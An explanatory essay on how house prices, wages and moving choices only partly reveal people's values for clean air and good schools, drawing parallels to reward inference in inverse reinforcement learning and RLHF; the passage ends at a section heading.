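# When choices only partly reveal values: evidence from house prices and wages, and what it means for reward inference

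## How economists and machine learners infer values from choices

Revealed preferences are the values an observer infers from a person's choices. Economists use them to put a price on things that aren't sold directly. Suppose two towns offer similar jobs and flats, but one has cleaner air and its flats cost $720 a year more to rent. An economist who has ruled out other explanations for the gap will conclude that residents are willing to pay roughly that much for the cleaner air, since they could have accepted the dirtier air and kept the money. Engineers who build AI systems reason in much the same way when they infer what a system should aim for from the routes drivers take or from which of two answers a reader prefers.

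Economists and machine learners both infer values from behaviour, so they can detect a value only if it has changed behaviour. Some residents of the dirtier town may care a great deal about their lungs but be unable to move, and others may not know that the air is bad. The rent gap between the towns will then be narrow. When a value barely changes what people do, does an observer wrongly conclude that the value is small? House prices and wages are useful for answering this question because economists have long checked estimates based on them against other evidence, and because the equations are nearly the same as those used in machine learning.

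Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, traces the economic idea of inferring values from choices to Paul Samuelson. In 1938, Samuelson set out a consistency condition for shoppers: someone who buys one basket of goods when they could afford another should not buy the second on a different day when they could afford the first. In 1967, Sydney Afriat proved that a finite record of purchases fits some well-behaved utility function (a score for how good each outcome is for the chooser) if and only if the purchases pass a test of this kind. Both methods use only observed purchases. The alternative is stated preference, which is what people say they value or would choose when asked.

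### Reading a value from rents and wages

For places to live, the standard tool is the Rosen–Roback model, which takes its name from a 1979 chapter by Sherwin Rosen and from Jennifer Roback's *Wages, rents, and the quality of life* (1982). It deals with amenities, meaning features of a place or job that people like and that nobody sells separately. (A disamenity is a feature they dislike.)

If one of two identical towns cleans its air, some workers move there from the other town because it has better air and, at first, the same pay and rents. The newcomers bid up rents and compete for jobs. Local firms now pay more for their land, so they can break even only if they pay less for labour. People stop moving when higher rent and lower pay together cancel the benefit of the cleaner air for the marginal mover, the person indifferent between the two towns. Economists call the change in house or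 land prices capitalization. The pay that workers give up is a compensating wage differential, a term that also covers the extra pay employers must offer when something about a job is unpleasant.

The formula follows in a few lines, which Zidar (2018), in *Overview of Spatial Public Finance and the Rosen-Roback Model*, sets out for graduate students. Write s for the level of the amenity, w for income, r for the rent per square metre and h for the number of square metres a household rents. Let V(w, r, s) be the highest utility the household can reach. If no one gains by moving, V is the same everywhere, so any effect of s on V must cancel against the changes in income and rent that come with it:

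V_w · w′(s) + V_r · r′(s) + V_s = 0

Each subscript marks the effect on V of a small rise in that one variable, while w′(s) and r′(s) are the gradients, the amounts by which income and rent change as the amenity improves. A household with h square metres loses h dollars when the rent per square metre rises by a dollar, so V_r = −h · V_w. Substituting this and dividing by V_w, the worth of one more dollar, gives

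V_s / V_w = h · r′(s) − w′(s)

The left side is willingness to pay, the most money the household would give up for a little more of the amenity. The right side is the quantity of housing times the rent gradient, minus the income gradient.

In the two-town example, a 90-square-metre flat might rent for $8 more per square metre per year where the air is clean, and the same job might turn out to pay $400 a year less there. Willingness to pay for the cleaner air would then be 90 × 8 − (−400) = $1,120 a year. Rents alone would give $720, a little under two-thirds of that. If the cleaner town's air has 4 micrograms fewer fine particles per cubic metre, each microgram of reduction is worth $280 a year to the household.

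How the value divides between rents and wages depends on the firms. Zidar works through a special case in which firms use no land and clean air doesn't affect their output. They must then pay the same wage everywhere to break even, so rents reflect the whole $1,120. In the general case, the value to the town's workers and firms combined equals the change in the total value of its land, including business sites.

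The calculation must account for taxes, because a worker who earns a dollar less loses less than a dollar of take-home pay. In *What Are Cities Worth?*, Albouy (2009) rewrote the formula in percentages and calibrated it to the United States. The calibration sets housing and other local goods at 36% of household spending, wages at 75% of income, and the marginal tax rate at 36.1%. If a city's housing costs are 10% above average and its wages are 2% below, its quality of life is worth 0.36 × 10 + (1 − 0.361) × 0.75 × 2, or about 4.6% of income. Ignoring the tax would give 5.1%.

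*Urban Amenities* (Almagro, 2026) defines the utility of a place as its amenities, plus weighted wages, minus weighted rents. If utility is equal across places, solving for amenities gives a residual, which is whatever wages and rents leave unexplained. Anything else that affects wages or rents can therefore be mistaken for an amenity or hide one. Productive firms are an obvious example, since they push up both. The published version of Albouy's paper (2016) found that productivity accounts for more of the wage and housing-cost differences between American metropolitan areas than quality of life does. To value one feature, economists therefore fit a hedonic model, which estimates the feature's value from how prices or wages vary with it while other features stay fixed. Much of the skill is in finding places where the other features do stay fixed.

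### Reading a reward function from actions and ratings

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error to maximize a reward function, which scores states or actions by how good they are. This function is easy to write down for chess (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw), but not for scrambling an egg. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, instead estimates the reward function from somebody's observed sequence of actions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) contrasts this with plain imitation, where the program copies what the expert did in each situation. A program that has the expert's reward function can also work out what to do in situations the expert never met. Economists want utility functions for a similar reason, to predict how people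 would respond to a tax or law that nobody has yet tried.

The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Its engineers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%.

Travellers are not perfectly consistent, so the learner needs some rule for how reward turns into choice. The usual rule is the Boltzmann choice model, which makes the probability of an option proportional to the exponential of its scaled value:

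P(i) = exp(β · R_i) / Σ_j exp(β · R_j)

Here R_i is the reward of option i, the sum runs over all the options, and β sets how closely choice follows reward. At β = 0 people pick at random, and at a very high β they nearly always take the best option. If a motorway has a reward of 2 and a back road has a reward of 1, then at β = 1 drivers take the motorway 73% of the time. Reward inference, which means estimating a person's reward function from behaviour or feedback, applies the rule in reverse. The learner sees 73% of drivers take the motorway and infers that its reward is higher by 1.

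IRL applies the rule to sequences of choices. It replaces R_i with the reward of an action now plus the discounted value of everything the person can expect afterwards, because a sensible driver may accept a slow side street that leads to a fast road. If drivers split evenly between a flat route and a hilly one that is four minutes shorter, and the routes are otherwise alike, the learner concludes that the hill is as bad as four minutes of driving. These drivers are like the marginal mover, except that the trade-off is in minutes instead of rent.

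Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses judgements where IRL uses actions. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of short video clips of a program at work and asked which clip they preferred. With language models the pair is usually two answers to the same prompt. The pairwise comparison model, known as Bradley–Terry after the statisticians who proposed it in 1952, gives the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B as

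P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If raters prefer A over B three times out of four, the reward gap between them is ln 3, or about 1.1. Christiano and colleagues compare this method to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. Engineers fit a reward model, usually a neural network, to many thousands of these judgements. They then train the language model to score highly on the reward model, with a penalty for moving too far from the original language model.

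In the 2017 procedure, raters could mark two clips as equally good or say they could not compare them. The researchers kept the ties but left the incomparable pairs out of the database, so whatever made those pairs hard to compare had no influence on the reward function.

### The same formula in both fields

The Boltzmann model will look familiar to anyone who has studied housing demand. In the late 1970s the economist McFadden, in *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location*, split a household's utility from a dwelling into two parts, V_n + ε_n. The first depends on things the economist can observe, such as rent, the journey to work and public services. The second gathers up everything the household responds to that the economist cannot see. If the unseen parts are independent across dwellings and follow a particular bell-like curve, the extreme value distribution, the household picks dwelling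 n with probability

P(n) = exp(V_n) / Σ_m exp(V_m)

This is the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 and V in place of R. With two options, it reduces to the pairwise comparison model. McFadden credited the formula to the psychologist Duncan Luce, and Christiano and colleagues also trace their model to Luce. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that, for choices over time, the economists' model and a standard form of IRL satisfy identical equations, so the same rewards generate the same behaviour in both.

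Economists and machine learners interpret the randomness in choices differently. In McFadden's account, a household that picks the seemingly worse dwelling isn't making a mistake. It is responding to something the economist missed, perhaps a grandmother two streets away. In the form of IRL that Kang discusses, the person simply gets a bonus for keeping choices varied. Kang points out that no record of states and actions can tell these two accounts apart. Many engineers read β more loosely, as a measure of how error-prone people are. This matters for anyone looking for hidden values, because the same data can be read as showing that the household values living near the grandmother or that it chose in error.

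Economists also have the advantage that rent is one of the features in their model, so they can convert every other estimate into money. If a microgram of particles lowers V by 0.14 and $1,000 of annual rent lowers it by 0.5, a microgram is equivalent to 0.14 / 0.5 × $1,000, or $280, of extra annual rent. Raters in RLHF see no price, and the reward model's scores have no natural unit or zero point. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that the zero point is arbitrary because adding the same constant to the scores of both answers to a prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged.

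The two fields also share a flaw, which McFadden identified in his work on housing choice. Suppose households like a flat in the clean town and a flat in the dirty town equally, so half choose each. A developer then adds an identical flat next door to the one in the clean town. If households treat the two identical flats as one option, half will still choose the dirty town and a quarter will choose each flat in the clean town. An observer who applies the plain logit formula to each flat separately will conclude that each flat in the clean town is worth less than the one in the dirty town, by ln 2 or about 0.7, even though nobody's tastes have changed. McFadden's remedy was a nested version of the model that groups similar dwellings.

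One more term connects this with Rosen and Roback's model. In the simplest version of their model, all workers have the same tastes and end up equally well off everywhere. Almagro describes how Enrico Moretti, in 2011, added a term ε for each worker's personal attachment to each town, which makes the choice of town probabilistic and turns the model of rents and wages into a discrete choice model. Most people in each town then strictly prefer to be there, and the price difference reflects only the marginal mover's valuation.

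### What both methods take for granted

To infer from people's choices how much they value a feature, economists and machine learners both need four conditions to hold. The options must differ in that feature, and the choosers must know that they do. Switching between options must be free, or the observer must have modelled its cost. Everyone the feature affects must take part in the choice.

A choice can reveal how much someone values a feature only if the options differ in that feature. A choice between two equally smoky towns carries no information about clean air, and in the pairwise model anything that adds equally to r(A) and r(B) cancels out. The observer's model must also include the feature. Rawat shows what happens otherwise in a simulated job search, where jobs differ in pay and in an amenity score from 0 to 6, and better-paid jobs tend to have worse amenities. A simulated worker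 who cares about both compares pairs of career histories, and several learners try to recover the worker's preferences from those comparisons. A learner with the right model got within 0.1% of the best attainable result from 25 comparisons. Another learner, which treated every job as having average amenities, was still at 91% of the best attainable result with 5,000 comparisons. In one run with that much data, it accepted jobs with an average amenity score of 3.0, where the best policy would have averaged 4.8. The worker's taste for amenities affected the comparisons, but the learner's model had no way to represent it. This is a case of misspecification, a mismatch between how people choose and how the learner assumes they choose.

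People choose a house, a job or an answer based on what they believe about it. A tenant who cannot detect smog will not pay higher rent to avoid it, and a rater who does not notice that an answer cites an invented court case will not lower its score for that.

Roback assumed that moving to another city costs nothing, but the result can hold without that assumption. Krupka and Donaldson, in *Wages, Rents and Heterogeneous Moving Costs*, note that it still holds if the marginal migrant faces moving costs, and Albouy adds that the model needs only a large enough group of mobile households, not a fully mobile population. Still, Bayer, Keohane and Timmins (2009), in *Migration and hedonic valuation*, show that when moving is costly, differences in house prices and wages may no longer reflect the value of the amenity. Almagro lists other awkward consequences of assuming free movement, among them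 that utility is equal everywhere, so no city can be a worse place to live than another. Switching software can also be hard, so someone who stays on a social network because all their friends are there has not shown that they like its feed.

The condition about taking part is the only one whose failure more data cannot fix. Rents reflect the bids of people who rent or buy in that market. The interests of a child with asthma affect rents only to the extent that the parents bid on the child's behalf, and the interests of people in a village downwind of both towns do not affect them at all. Rawat raises the equivalent worry about RLHF, that a company pooling the judgements of an unrepresentative group of contractors gets a model that serves an implicit weighting of those contractors' preferences rather than what society wants.

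Even when all four conditions hold, several reward functions can fit all possible data of a given kind equally well. This is called partial identifiability.

### Measuring how much of a value gets through

The behavioural trace of a value is the difference that holding it makes to observable choices. Suppose that some drivers dislike hills, which makes the hilly route worse by 1 for them, that the routes are otherwise equally good, and that β = 1. These drivers take the flat route 73% of the time, while drivers who do not mind hills take it 50% of the time, so the trace is 23 percentage points. In a city where every road is flat, the trace would be zero, even though the same drivers would dislike hills just as much.

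The recovered share is the value inferred from behaviour divided by the best independent estimate of it. If rents and wages imply that clean air is worth $1,120 a year to a household, and the estimate from a careful study of a different kind is $2,800, the recovered share is 0.4. Rents alone would give a share of about 0.26. The share can also exceed 1, for instance when the cleaner town has better schools too and the economist doesn't separate the value of the schools from that of the air.

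The ratio is uncertain because its denominator is also an estimate. It may come from a survey, where people can name any sum without paying it, or from a second model of behaviour with its own assumptions. If the study that found $2,800 could as easily have found anything from $1,400 to $4,200, the recovered share lies between 0.27 and 0.8, so the price difference could reflect most of the value or only about a quarter of it. The two figures may also measure different things. A price difference gives the marginal mover's valuation, while a survey may average over everybody, including people who would never consider living in either town.

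A small effect on prices may also mean that people do not care very much. Anyone convinced in advance that a value is large can always blame a low estimate on ignorance or moving costs, but a benchmark that is too high can also produce a low recovered share. Direct evidence about these conditions can help distinguish the explanations. If the rent gap widens after a newspaper prints the pollution readings, ignorance was keeping it small. If residents have known the readings for years, could move cheaply and have a cleaner town to move to, and the gap is still close to zero, the most likely explanation is that clean air is not worth much to them.

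## Clean air and good schools in house prices

Economists have used house prices to value clean air since the late 1960s, but for decades many of their estimates were implausible. Smith and Huang pooled 37 such studies in 1995 and found that the estimates varied widely. Many were close to zero, and some were negative, which would mean that buyers pay more for dirtier air. Bayer and colleagues give two reasons why house prices might barely reflect the value of clean air even when that value is sizeable. Factories and traffic come with jobs as well as pollution, so a polluted city may have high rents because of its jobs. Moving is also costly, and few people leave home for slightly cleaner air.

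### Moving costs and the price of clean air

In their example, a woman born in Detroit would pay $100 for the cleaner air of an otherwise identical neighbourhood in Tucson, but leaving home is as bad for her as losing $40. She will move only if the extra cost of living in Tucson, counting both house prices and any lost income, is less than $60. If she is the marginal mover, that extra cost settles at $60, and an economist who takes it as her willingness to pay for the air underestimates the true figure by 40%. The bias depends on how much she minds leaving home relative to how much she values the cleaner air. If the air were worth $1,000 to her, the same $40 would make the estimate only 4% too low.

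The Rosen–Roback formula needs one more term to allow for this. Let M(s) be the cost of moving to a place with amenity level s, and V_M the effect on utility of a little more of that cost. The condition that nobody gains by moving then gives

V_s / V_w = h · r′(s) − w′(s) − (V_M / V_w) · M′(s)

The first two terms on the right are the familiar ones for rent and income. V_M is negative because moving costs make people worse off. If nicer places are harder to reach (M′ is positive), the last term therefore adds to willingness to pay, and the first two terms alone understate it. In the Detroit example, the first two terms add up to $60 and the last term is $40. If every move costs the same, M′ is zero and the original formula holds.

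No dataset records M, since most of it is the distress of living far from family and familiar places. Americans also start from different places, so no single equation of this kind holds for all of them. Bayer and colleagues therefore modelled the choice of city directly, in two stages. They took census samples of 10,000 household heads under 35 in each of 1990 and 2000, and estimated what each would earn in each of 242 metropolitan areas. They then fitted a version of the Boltzmann formula, in which a household chooses city j with probability

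P(j) = exp(σ · (ln I_j − m_j + θ_j)) / Σ_k exp(σ · (ln I_k − m_k + θ_k))

Here I_j is the household's expected income in city j, m_j is the utility the household loses by living that far from its head's birthplace, θ_j is the city's general appeal, and σ has the same role as β. A city that draws many people from far away despite modest pay gets a high θ_j.

The fitted moving costs, in units of log income, are 4.31 for leaving the state of birth, 5.58 for leaving the region and 6.46 for leaving the wider quarter of the country. Taken literally, 4.31 means that a household would need more than 70 times its income to make up for leaving its home state. Homesickness alone surely doesn't explain a figure that large. The term probably includes everything that keeps people near their birthplace, including that many of them never think of living anywhere else.

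In the second stage, the economists asked how each city's appeal, adjusted for housing costs, changed between 1990 and 2000 as its air changed. The other problem was that booming cities are both attractive and polluted, so the economists used particles that blow in from elsewhere. They took a model built for the US Environmental Protection Agency, which links emissions from nearly 6,000 sources to the air in each county, and counted only sources at least 80 kilometres away. For example, a coal-fired power plant in western Tennessee is one of the three largest distant contributors to air pollution in Raleigh–Durham, North Carolina. The plant is nearly 800 kilometres away, so its smoke reaches the city without bringing any jobs. Within regions, this distant pollution was essentially uncorrelated with local employment, income or the number of factories. Economists call such a variable an instrument,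 and it let them use only the part of the change in pollution that had nothing to do with the local economy.

With the instrument but without moving costs, a 1% fall in particles went with a 0.63% rise in house prices. Housing took about 20% of income, so this amounts to 0.126% of income. At the median income of $15,679 (in 1982–84 dollars) and the median concentration of 36 micrograms per cubic metre, one microgram less was worth

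0.126 × 15,679 / 36 ≈ $55 a year

Wages added nothing, because the effect of pollution on income disappeared once the economists used the instrument. The location model gave $149 to $185 for the same microgram. The $55 is 37% of the lower figure and 30% of the higher one, and Bayer and colleagues conclude that only a third of the value of the cleaner air of the 1990s reached house prices.

Even $55 was high compared with earlier estimates. The best-known came from Kenneth Chay and Michael Greenstone, who in *Does Air Quality Matter?* (2005) used the Clean Air Act of 1970 as a natural experiment. The act imposed stricter rules on counties whose pollution exceeded a federal limit, so similar counties on either side of the limit had to clean up to different degrees. A 1% fall in particles raised house prices by 0.20% to 0.35%, which Bayer and colleagues convert to about $22 per microgram. They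 attribute part of the difference to rising incomes between the 1970s and the 1990s.

### A negative price for clean air in China

If moving costs make house prices understate the value of clean air, the gap should be larger where moving is harder. Under China's household registration system, the *hukou*, migrants without local registration do not get the same access to public schools and medical care as locals. In *Willingness to Pay for Clean Air in China*, Freeman, Liang and colleagues (2017) fitted a similar two-stage model to 61,536 households in 285 Chinese cities, using the 2005 census and satellite measurements of fine particles. In their model, moving costs depend on distance from the city of registration and on the type of city the household moves to, since Beijing and Shanghai are the hardest places to register but offer migrants the most work.

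The two instruments were based on large coal-fired power plants within 500 kilometres of each city. One measured how closely the prevailing wind lined up with whichever plant was most directly upwind, and the other measured how much coal the upwind plants burned. The central government allocates the plants' electricity, much of it to distant provinces, so a plant upwind should affect a city's air much more than its economy.

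The conventional method gave clean air a negative value. Households in dirtier cities paid more for housing and earned less, which on the standard interpretation means they were willing to pay for dirtier air. Using the instruments brought the estimate closer to zero, but it stayed negative. The location model gave a positive value, with the median household willing to pay $21.70 a year for a one-microgram reduction in particles, or about 1.5% of its income of $1,481. The American estimates are 0.95–1.2% of income, though for a broader class of particles.

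The change of sign fits the moving-cost account, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Freeman and colleagues judge the negative estimates unreasonable, and they must be right that people don't like smog. A positive estimate is therefore more believable, but its sign does not show that its size is right. Besides moving costs, they attribute the reversal partly to the conventional method's assumption that households can choose from a smooth range of places. In China, few cities combine clean air with good jobs and services. Official readings of fine particles did not appear until 2014, so many households in 2005 may not have known how bad their air was. The location model cannot correct for that, because it also estimates tastes from where people chose to live.

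### What happens to prices when schools improve

Moving costs should matter much less for schools, because a family can often reach a better one by moving a few streets, keeping its jobs and friends. Bayer and colleagues expected the bias to be quite small for schools. Changes in house prices can still differ from what parents would pay for better schools. Kuminoff and Pope (2014), in *Do “Capitalization Effects” for Public Goods Reveal the Public's Willingness to Pay?*, trace this error to the price schedule, which gives the market price of a home at each level of school quality. The schedule's slope at any moment is the price of slightly better schooling, and each family chooses a home where that price equals the most it would pay for the improvement. When many schools improve, families bid differently and the whole schedule shifts, so a comparison of prices before and after uses points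 from two different schedules.

Suppose one district has an average test score of 60 and another has 80, and homes are otherwise alike. Buyers pay $3,000 per point, so homes in the better district cost $60,000 more. The weaker district then rises to 70. Good schools are now less scarce, so the price of a point falls to $2,500, and with a 10-point gap, homes in the better district cost only $25,000 more. Homes in the improved district have gained $35,000 relative to the others for a 10-point improvement, so an economist who looks at price changes will report $3,500 per point, which is more than buyers paid at either date.

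If the better district had improved instead, from 80 to 90, the score gap would have grown to 30 points and the price gap to $75,000. The same economist would have reported $1,500 per point, half of what parents were paying at the start.

More generally, let p₁ and p₂ be the price of a point before and after, D the size of the improvement, and G the improving district's initial lead over the other (negative if it was behind). The price gap goes from p₁ · G to p₂ · (G + D), so the price change per point is

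p₂ + (p₂ − p₁) · G / D

The first term is what parents pay per point after the change, and the second is an error caused by the schedule moving. The error is zero if the schedule doesn't move, and it averages out across many districts if their improvements are unrelated to their starting levels. A simulation in Kuminoff and Pope's appendix shows the same pattern. Average willingness to pay for a unit of the public good was $15 before an improvement and about $12 after it. Price changes implied $18.12 when the worst areas improved most, $6.03 when the best areas did, and $12.08 when improvements were unrelated to the starting level.

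In real housing markets, price schedules shift considerably over time. Kuminoff and Pope studied Fairfax in Virginia, Portland, Philadelphia, Detroit and Los Angeles, comparing homes within 0.2 miles of a school boundary with homes just across it. These neighbours share most local amenities but attend different schools. In Detroit, a 1% higher test score went with a 0.21% higher price in 2003 and a 0.57% higher price in 2007. In Portland, the premium fell from 0.20% to 0.04% over the same period.

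In Detroit, the neighbourhoods with the lowest scores tended to make the largest gains. This makes G negative in the formula while p₂ − p₁ is positive, so price changes will understate what parents are willing to pay. Across the five areas, Kuminoff and Pope found that price changes understated willingness to pay by as much as 75%, which is a recovered share of 0.25.

Factors other than better schools could also move the price schedule. Detroit house prices fell by about a quarter between 2003 and 2007. In *Public School Quality Valuation Over the Business Cycle*, Gabriel, Hearey and colleagues (2016) found that the premium for good schools in Los Angeles rose in downturns and fell in booms from 2000 to 2013. Families may have wanted good schools just as much throughout, even as the premium changed.

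The boundary comparison used as the benchmark may not isolate the value of schools. In Los Angeles, homes on the higher-scoring side were on average 84 square feet larger and three and a half years newer. Kuminoff and Pope controlled for both differences, but Maheshri and Whaley (2024) found that residents and amenities also change abruptly at many kinds of boundary, including those of school zones. If buyers pay partly for richer neighbours, the benchmark overstates the value of the school, and the true recovered share is above 0.25.

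Kuminoff and Jarrah's *A New Approach to Computing Hedonic Equilibria* (2009) avoids this difficulty by simulating a market in which every household's tastes are known. The program auctions each home repeatedly, with the winner paying one step more than the second-highest bid, until prices stop falling. In an example with three households, one gets its home for $42,289 because the next bidder would pay at most $42,288. The price reveals the most the runner-up would pay, but only a minimum for the winner. (Rents have the same limitation when a law changes, since they too depend on the household that is only just willing to move.) When Kuminoff and Jarrah fitted the program to San Joaquin County, California, and simulated improvements to some of its schools, price changes overstated willingness to pay in the worst district and understated it in the best.

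### Where the value goes when builders can build

In all these examples, the number of homes stays fixed. If builders can add homes cheaply, an improvement draws in new residents without raising prices much. Between 2000 and 2010, fine-particle concentrations fell by 31% in Los Angeles and 26% in Atlanta. Real house prices rose by 72% in Los Angeles, where hills, sea and regulations restrict building, but by only 5% in Atlanta, where building is easy. Atlanta's population grew by 24%, compared with 3% in Los Angeles.

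Cleaner air was only one of many things going on in the two cities. *Where does Air Quality Matter?* (Chakma and Krause, 2024) isolates its effect by using federal limits on fine particles that took effect in 2005 and forced areas above them to clean up. Where building was hardest, a one-microgram drop in fine particles raised house prices by 8.7% and had no clear effect on population. Where building was easiest, the same drop raised the population by 5.7% and had no clear effect on prices. An economist who looked only at prices in the second group would conclude that nobody there cared about the air, even though cleaner air was attracting residents.

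On average, prices rose by $6,570 per home for each microgram. To correct for the missing supply response, Chakma and Krause used published estimates of how readily each area adds housing, and got $7,360 to $14,384. House prices would then reflect between 46% and 89% of the value. The range is wide because the result depends on which supply estimates they used, and those estimates may not suit this purpose. *Quality, Inequality and Understanding Housing Markets* (Louie, Mondragon and colleagues, 2026) argues that the supply response is not a fixed property of a city, because it differs between cheap and expensive homes and spills over from one area to another.

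Building restrictions also affect whose values appear in prices. The usual hedonic model assumes that an amenity raises the price of every home by the same percentage. Banzhaf and Mangum (2026), in *Capitalization as a Two-Part Tariff*, show why this fails when a city limits the number of homes. If developers could divide land freely, they would keep splitting plots until a small home cost no more per square metre than a large one. A cap on the number of homes stops them, and the right to have a home there at all becomes scarce. The price of a home with h units of land or housing is then

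p = α + β · h

where β is the price per unit and α is a "ticket" for entering the neighbourhood, which costs the same whether the home is large or small.

Banzhaf and Mangum estimated tickets for more than 23,000 school attendance zones in over 140 American metropolitan areas. They ranked neighbourhoods by their amenities, including school test scores and air quality. A medium-sized home cost $40,200 more in a neighbourhood at the 75th percentile of this ranking than in one at the 25th, and $31,100 (77%) of the difference came from the higher ticket. In heavily regulated markets, the difference in the ticket alone was $42,200.

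Suppose the ticket for a better school zone costs $40,000. A flat that would otherwise sell for $100,000 sells for $140,000, and a house that would otherwise sell for $400,000 sells for $440,000. A model that applies the same percentage premium to both will estimate about 24%, which implies that the flat's buyers paid $24,000 for the school and the house's buyers $96,000, when each paid $40,000. Banzhaf and Mangum find this pattern in their estimates for schools. In many cities the premium rises only slightly with the size of the home, while the standard model implies that it rises steeply. The standard model therefore underestimates how much households in small homes, who are usually poorer, value better schools.

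### Evidence that ordinary price data can be good enough

Some recent evidence makes house prices look more reliable. Bell, Calder-Wang and Zhong (2023), in *Pricing Neighborhood Amenities*, argue that ordinary price data can give sensible values for clean air without a natural experiment or a model of moving costs. They attribute negative estimates to attractions of expensive, polluted places that economists fail to measure. Because no researcher could list all these attractions, Bell and colleagues looked for one variable that could stand in for them.

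They built it by applying PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages, to people's moves. A place ranks higher if people move there, especially from other highly ranked places. Suppose towns A, B and C are the same size, and in one year 5% of C's residents move to A and 15% move to B, while 5% of B's residents move to A. A and B have the same net gain, but A ranks first because it attracts people from B.

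Simply adding the ranking to a price regression as a control does not work well, because it measures quality imperfectly. Bell and colleagues instead predict the ranking score H from price p and pollution z, and take the ratio

price of pollution = −(∂H/∂z) / (∂H/∂p)

At a given price, a dirtier county must be better in other ways, so its expected score is higher. If one more unit of pollution raises the expected score as much as an extra $5,000 in price does, then buyers get a $5,000 discount for accepting that extra unit. The method assumes that a single index captures all unmeasured quality and that, among places of equal true quality, errors in the ranking are unrelated to pollution.

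*Measuring Housing Quality Using Revealed Preference* (Bell, Calder-Wang and Zhong, 2026) applied the newest version of the method to American counties in 2019. In an ordinary regression, prices were 0.146% higher for each 1% more pollution, which is the wrong sign. Adding the ranking as a control reduced this to 0.076%. With the ratio method, prices fell by 0.41% for each 1% more pollution. This is close to the 0.20–0.35% fall that Chay and Greenstone found with their natural experiment, although the two studies measured pollution differently and are decades apart.

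This result weakens one argument for large moving costs. The conventional regression has the wrong sign in the United States as well as in China, even though the United States has no household registration. Bell and colleagues corrected the American estimate without mentioning moving costs. A negative conventional estimate can therefore come from unmeasured quality alone.

The agreement with Chay and Greenstone is less informative about how much people value clean air. Both studies estimate how house prices vary with pollution, and Bell and colleagues state that their figure is what a buyer would have to pay in the existing market. If their method worked perfectly in the Detroit example, it would return $60, which would confirm the size of the price gap but give no reason to think that the woman's willingness to pay was $60 rather than $100.

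The ranking also depends on who is able to move. The economist Krimmel points out in *Discussion of "Measuring Housing Quality Using Revealed Preference"* that it counts only moves that happened. A family that wanted to live in San Francisco but could not afford it adds nothing to the city's score. Remote places score too low, and people keep following relatives along old routes, which may partly explain why the 1990 and 2021 rankings have a correlation of 0.88. If building limits or distance lower the scores of unusually clean or dirty places, the errors in the ranking are related to pollution and the second assumption fails.

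### How far the shares depend on the benchmark

None of the benchmarks for clean air or schools is fully independent of the behaviour being tested. Bayer and colleagues take theirs from people's choice of city, and Kuminoff and Pope from price differences at school boundaries. Chakma and Krause scale up the same price effect they are checking. The shares therefore depend heavily on which model supplies the total.

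The figure of one third for clean air depends almost entirely on the location model and hardly on the instrument. Without the instrument, the conventional estimate would fall from $55 to about $26 and the location model's from $149 to $69, so the share would only change from 0.37 to 0.38. Unlike the conventional model, the location model includes moving costs and gives each household its own tastes for particular cities, whereas the basic Rosen–Roback model treats households as identical. The gap between $55 and $149 reflects both differences, so it can't all be attributed to moving costs.

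The location model also assumes that everyone gives clean air the same weight relative to income, and it treats a city's size as a sign of its appeal. Accounting for population separately lowers the estimated value of clean air by just under 20%. The share also depends on the numerator. Dividing Chay and Greenstone's $22 by the same $149 would give 0.15, although part of that difference reflects the lower incomes of the 1970s.

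Multiplying the corrections for moving costs and housing supply together isn't safe either, because it would count some of the value twice. The location model already uses the number of people who choose each city, so it picks up some of the value that appears as population growth in places like Atlanta. Even if a third of the value reaches prices because of moving costs, and prices contain only half of what they would if housing supply were fixed, the true share isn't necessarily a sixth.

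There is strong evidence that price changes can differ greatly from willingness to pay, because the reasons follow from simple arithmetic and the price schedules in Detroit and Portland did move. The evidence for any particular share is much weaker. One third is a reasonable central guess for clean air in American cities in the 1990s, but a model with different assumptions about why people stay near home could easily give a different figure. If people did not know how dirty their air was, the price estimate and the benchmark are both too low.

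## Smog and flood risk that buyers could not see

House prices depend on what buyers believe about a place, whether or not they are right. In *Inequality, information failures, and air pollution*, Hausman and Stolper (2021) describe a household that pays $100 more for house A than for house B, where the only difference is that A has one unit less of air pollution. An economist will conclude that the household values a unit of cleaner air at $100. But if the household thinks the difference is only half a unit, it is paying $200 per unit, and the economist's estimate is half what it should be. They borrow a comparison from the philosopher Daniel Hausman: Romeo takes poison because he thinks Juliet is dead, so his choice doesn't show that he would rather die than live with her.

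### A model of misjudged air

Gao, Song and Timmins (2021), in *The Role of Information in the Rosen-Roback Framework*, built this kind of mistake into the model of rents and wages. In their version, the utility of living in a city is

V = I · ρ^(−θ) · X^γ

where I is income, ρ is the price of housing, θ is the share of income that goes on housing, X is the level of the amenity and γ is how much people care about it. People don't observe X, though. They act as if its level were X^λ, so λ describes how they misperceive it. If nobody can gain by moving, perceived utility must be the same everywhere. Taking logarithms and asking what happens when X rises a little gives

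θ · ρ′/ρ − I′/I = λ · γ / X

The left side is what an economist can observe, the proportional changes in housing costs and income that come with a better amenity. Multiplying by income turns it into money, so the inferred value is λ · γ · I / X. The true value is γ · I / X, and the recovered share is therefore exactly λ. (For pollution the same formula holds with a negative γ.)

λ measures how strongly people perceive proportional differences in pollution between cities, not what fraction of the pollution they notice. In this model, people who think every city is half as polluted as it is will choose exactly as they would with perfect information, because the proportional differences are unchanged. If λ is 0.5, a city with four times as much pollution as another seems only twice as polluted. If λ is above 1, people exaggerate the differences and the inferred value is too high.

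Only the product of λ and γ affects prices. If one population sees the air clearly and another has a λ of 0.5 but cares twice as much, both will produce the same rents and wages. Data on more sales from the same period would only make the estimate of the product more precise. More judgements from raters who cannot see what a model did have the same limitation. To separate λ from γ, an economist has to ask people what they believe, or find an occasion when their beliefs changed and little else did.

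### China starts publishing its smog readings

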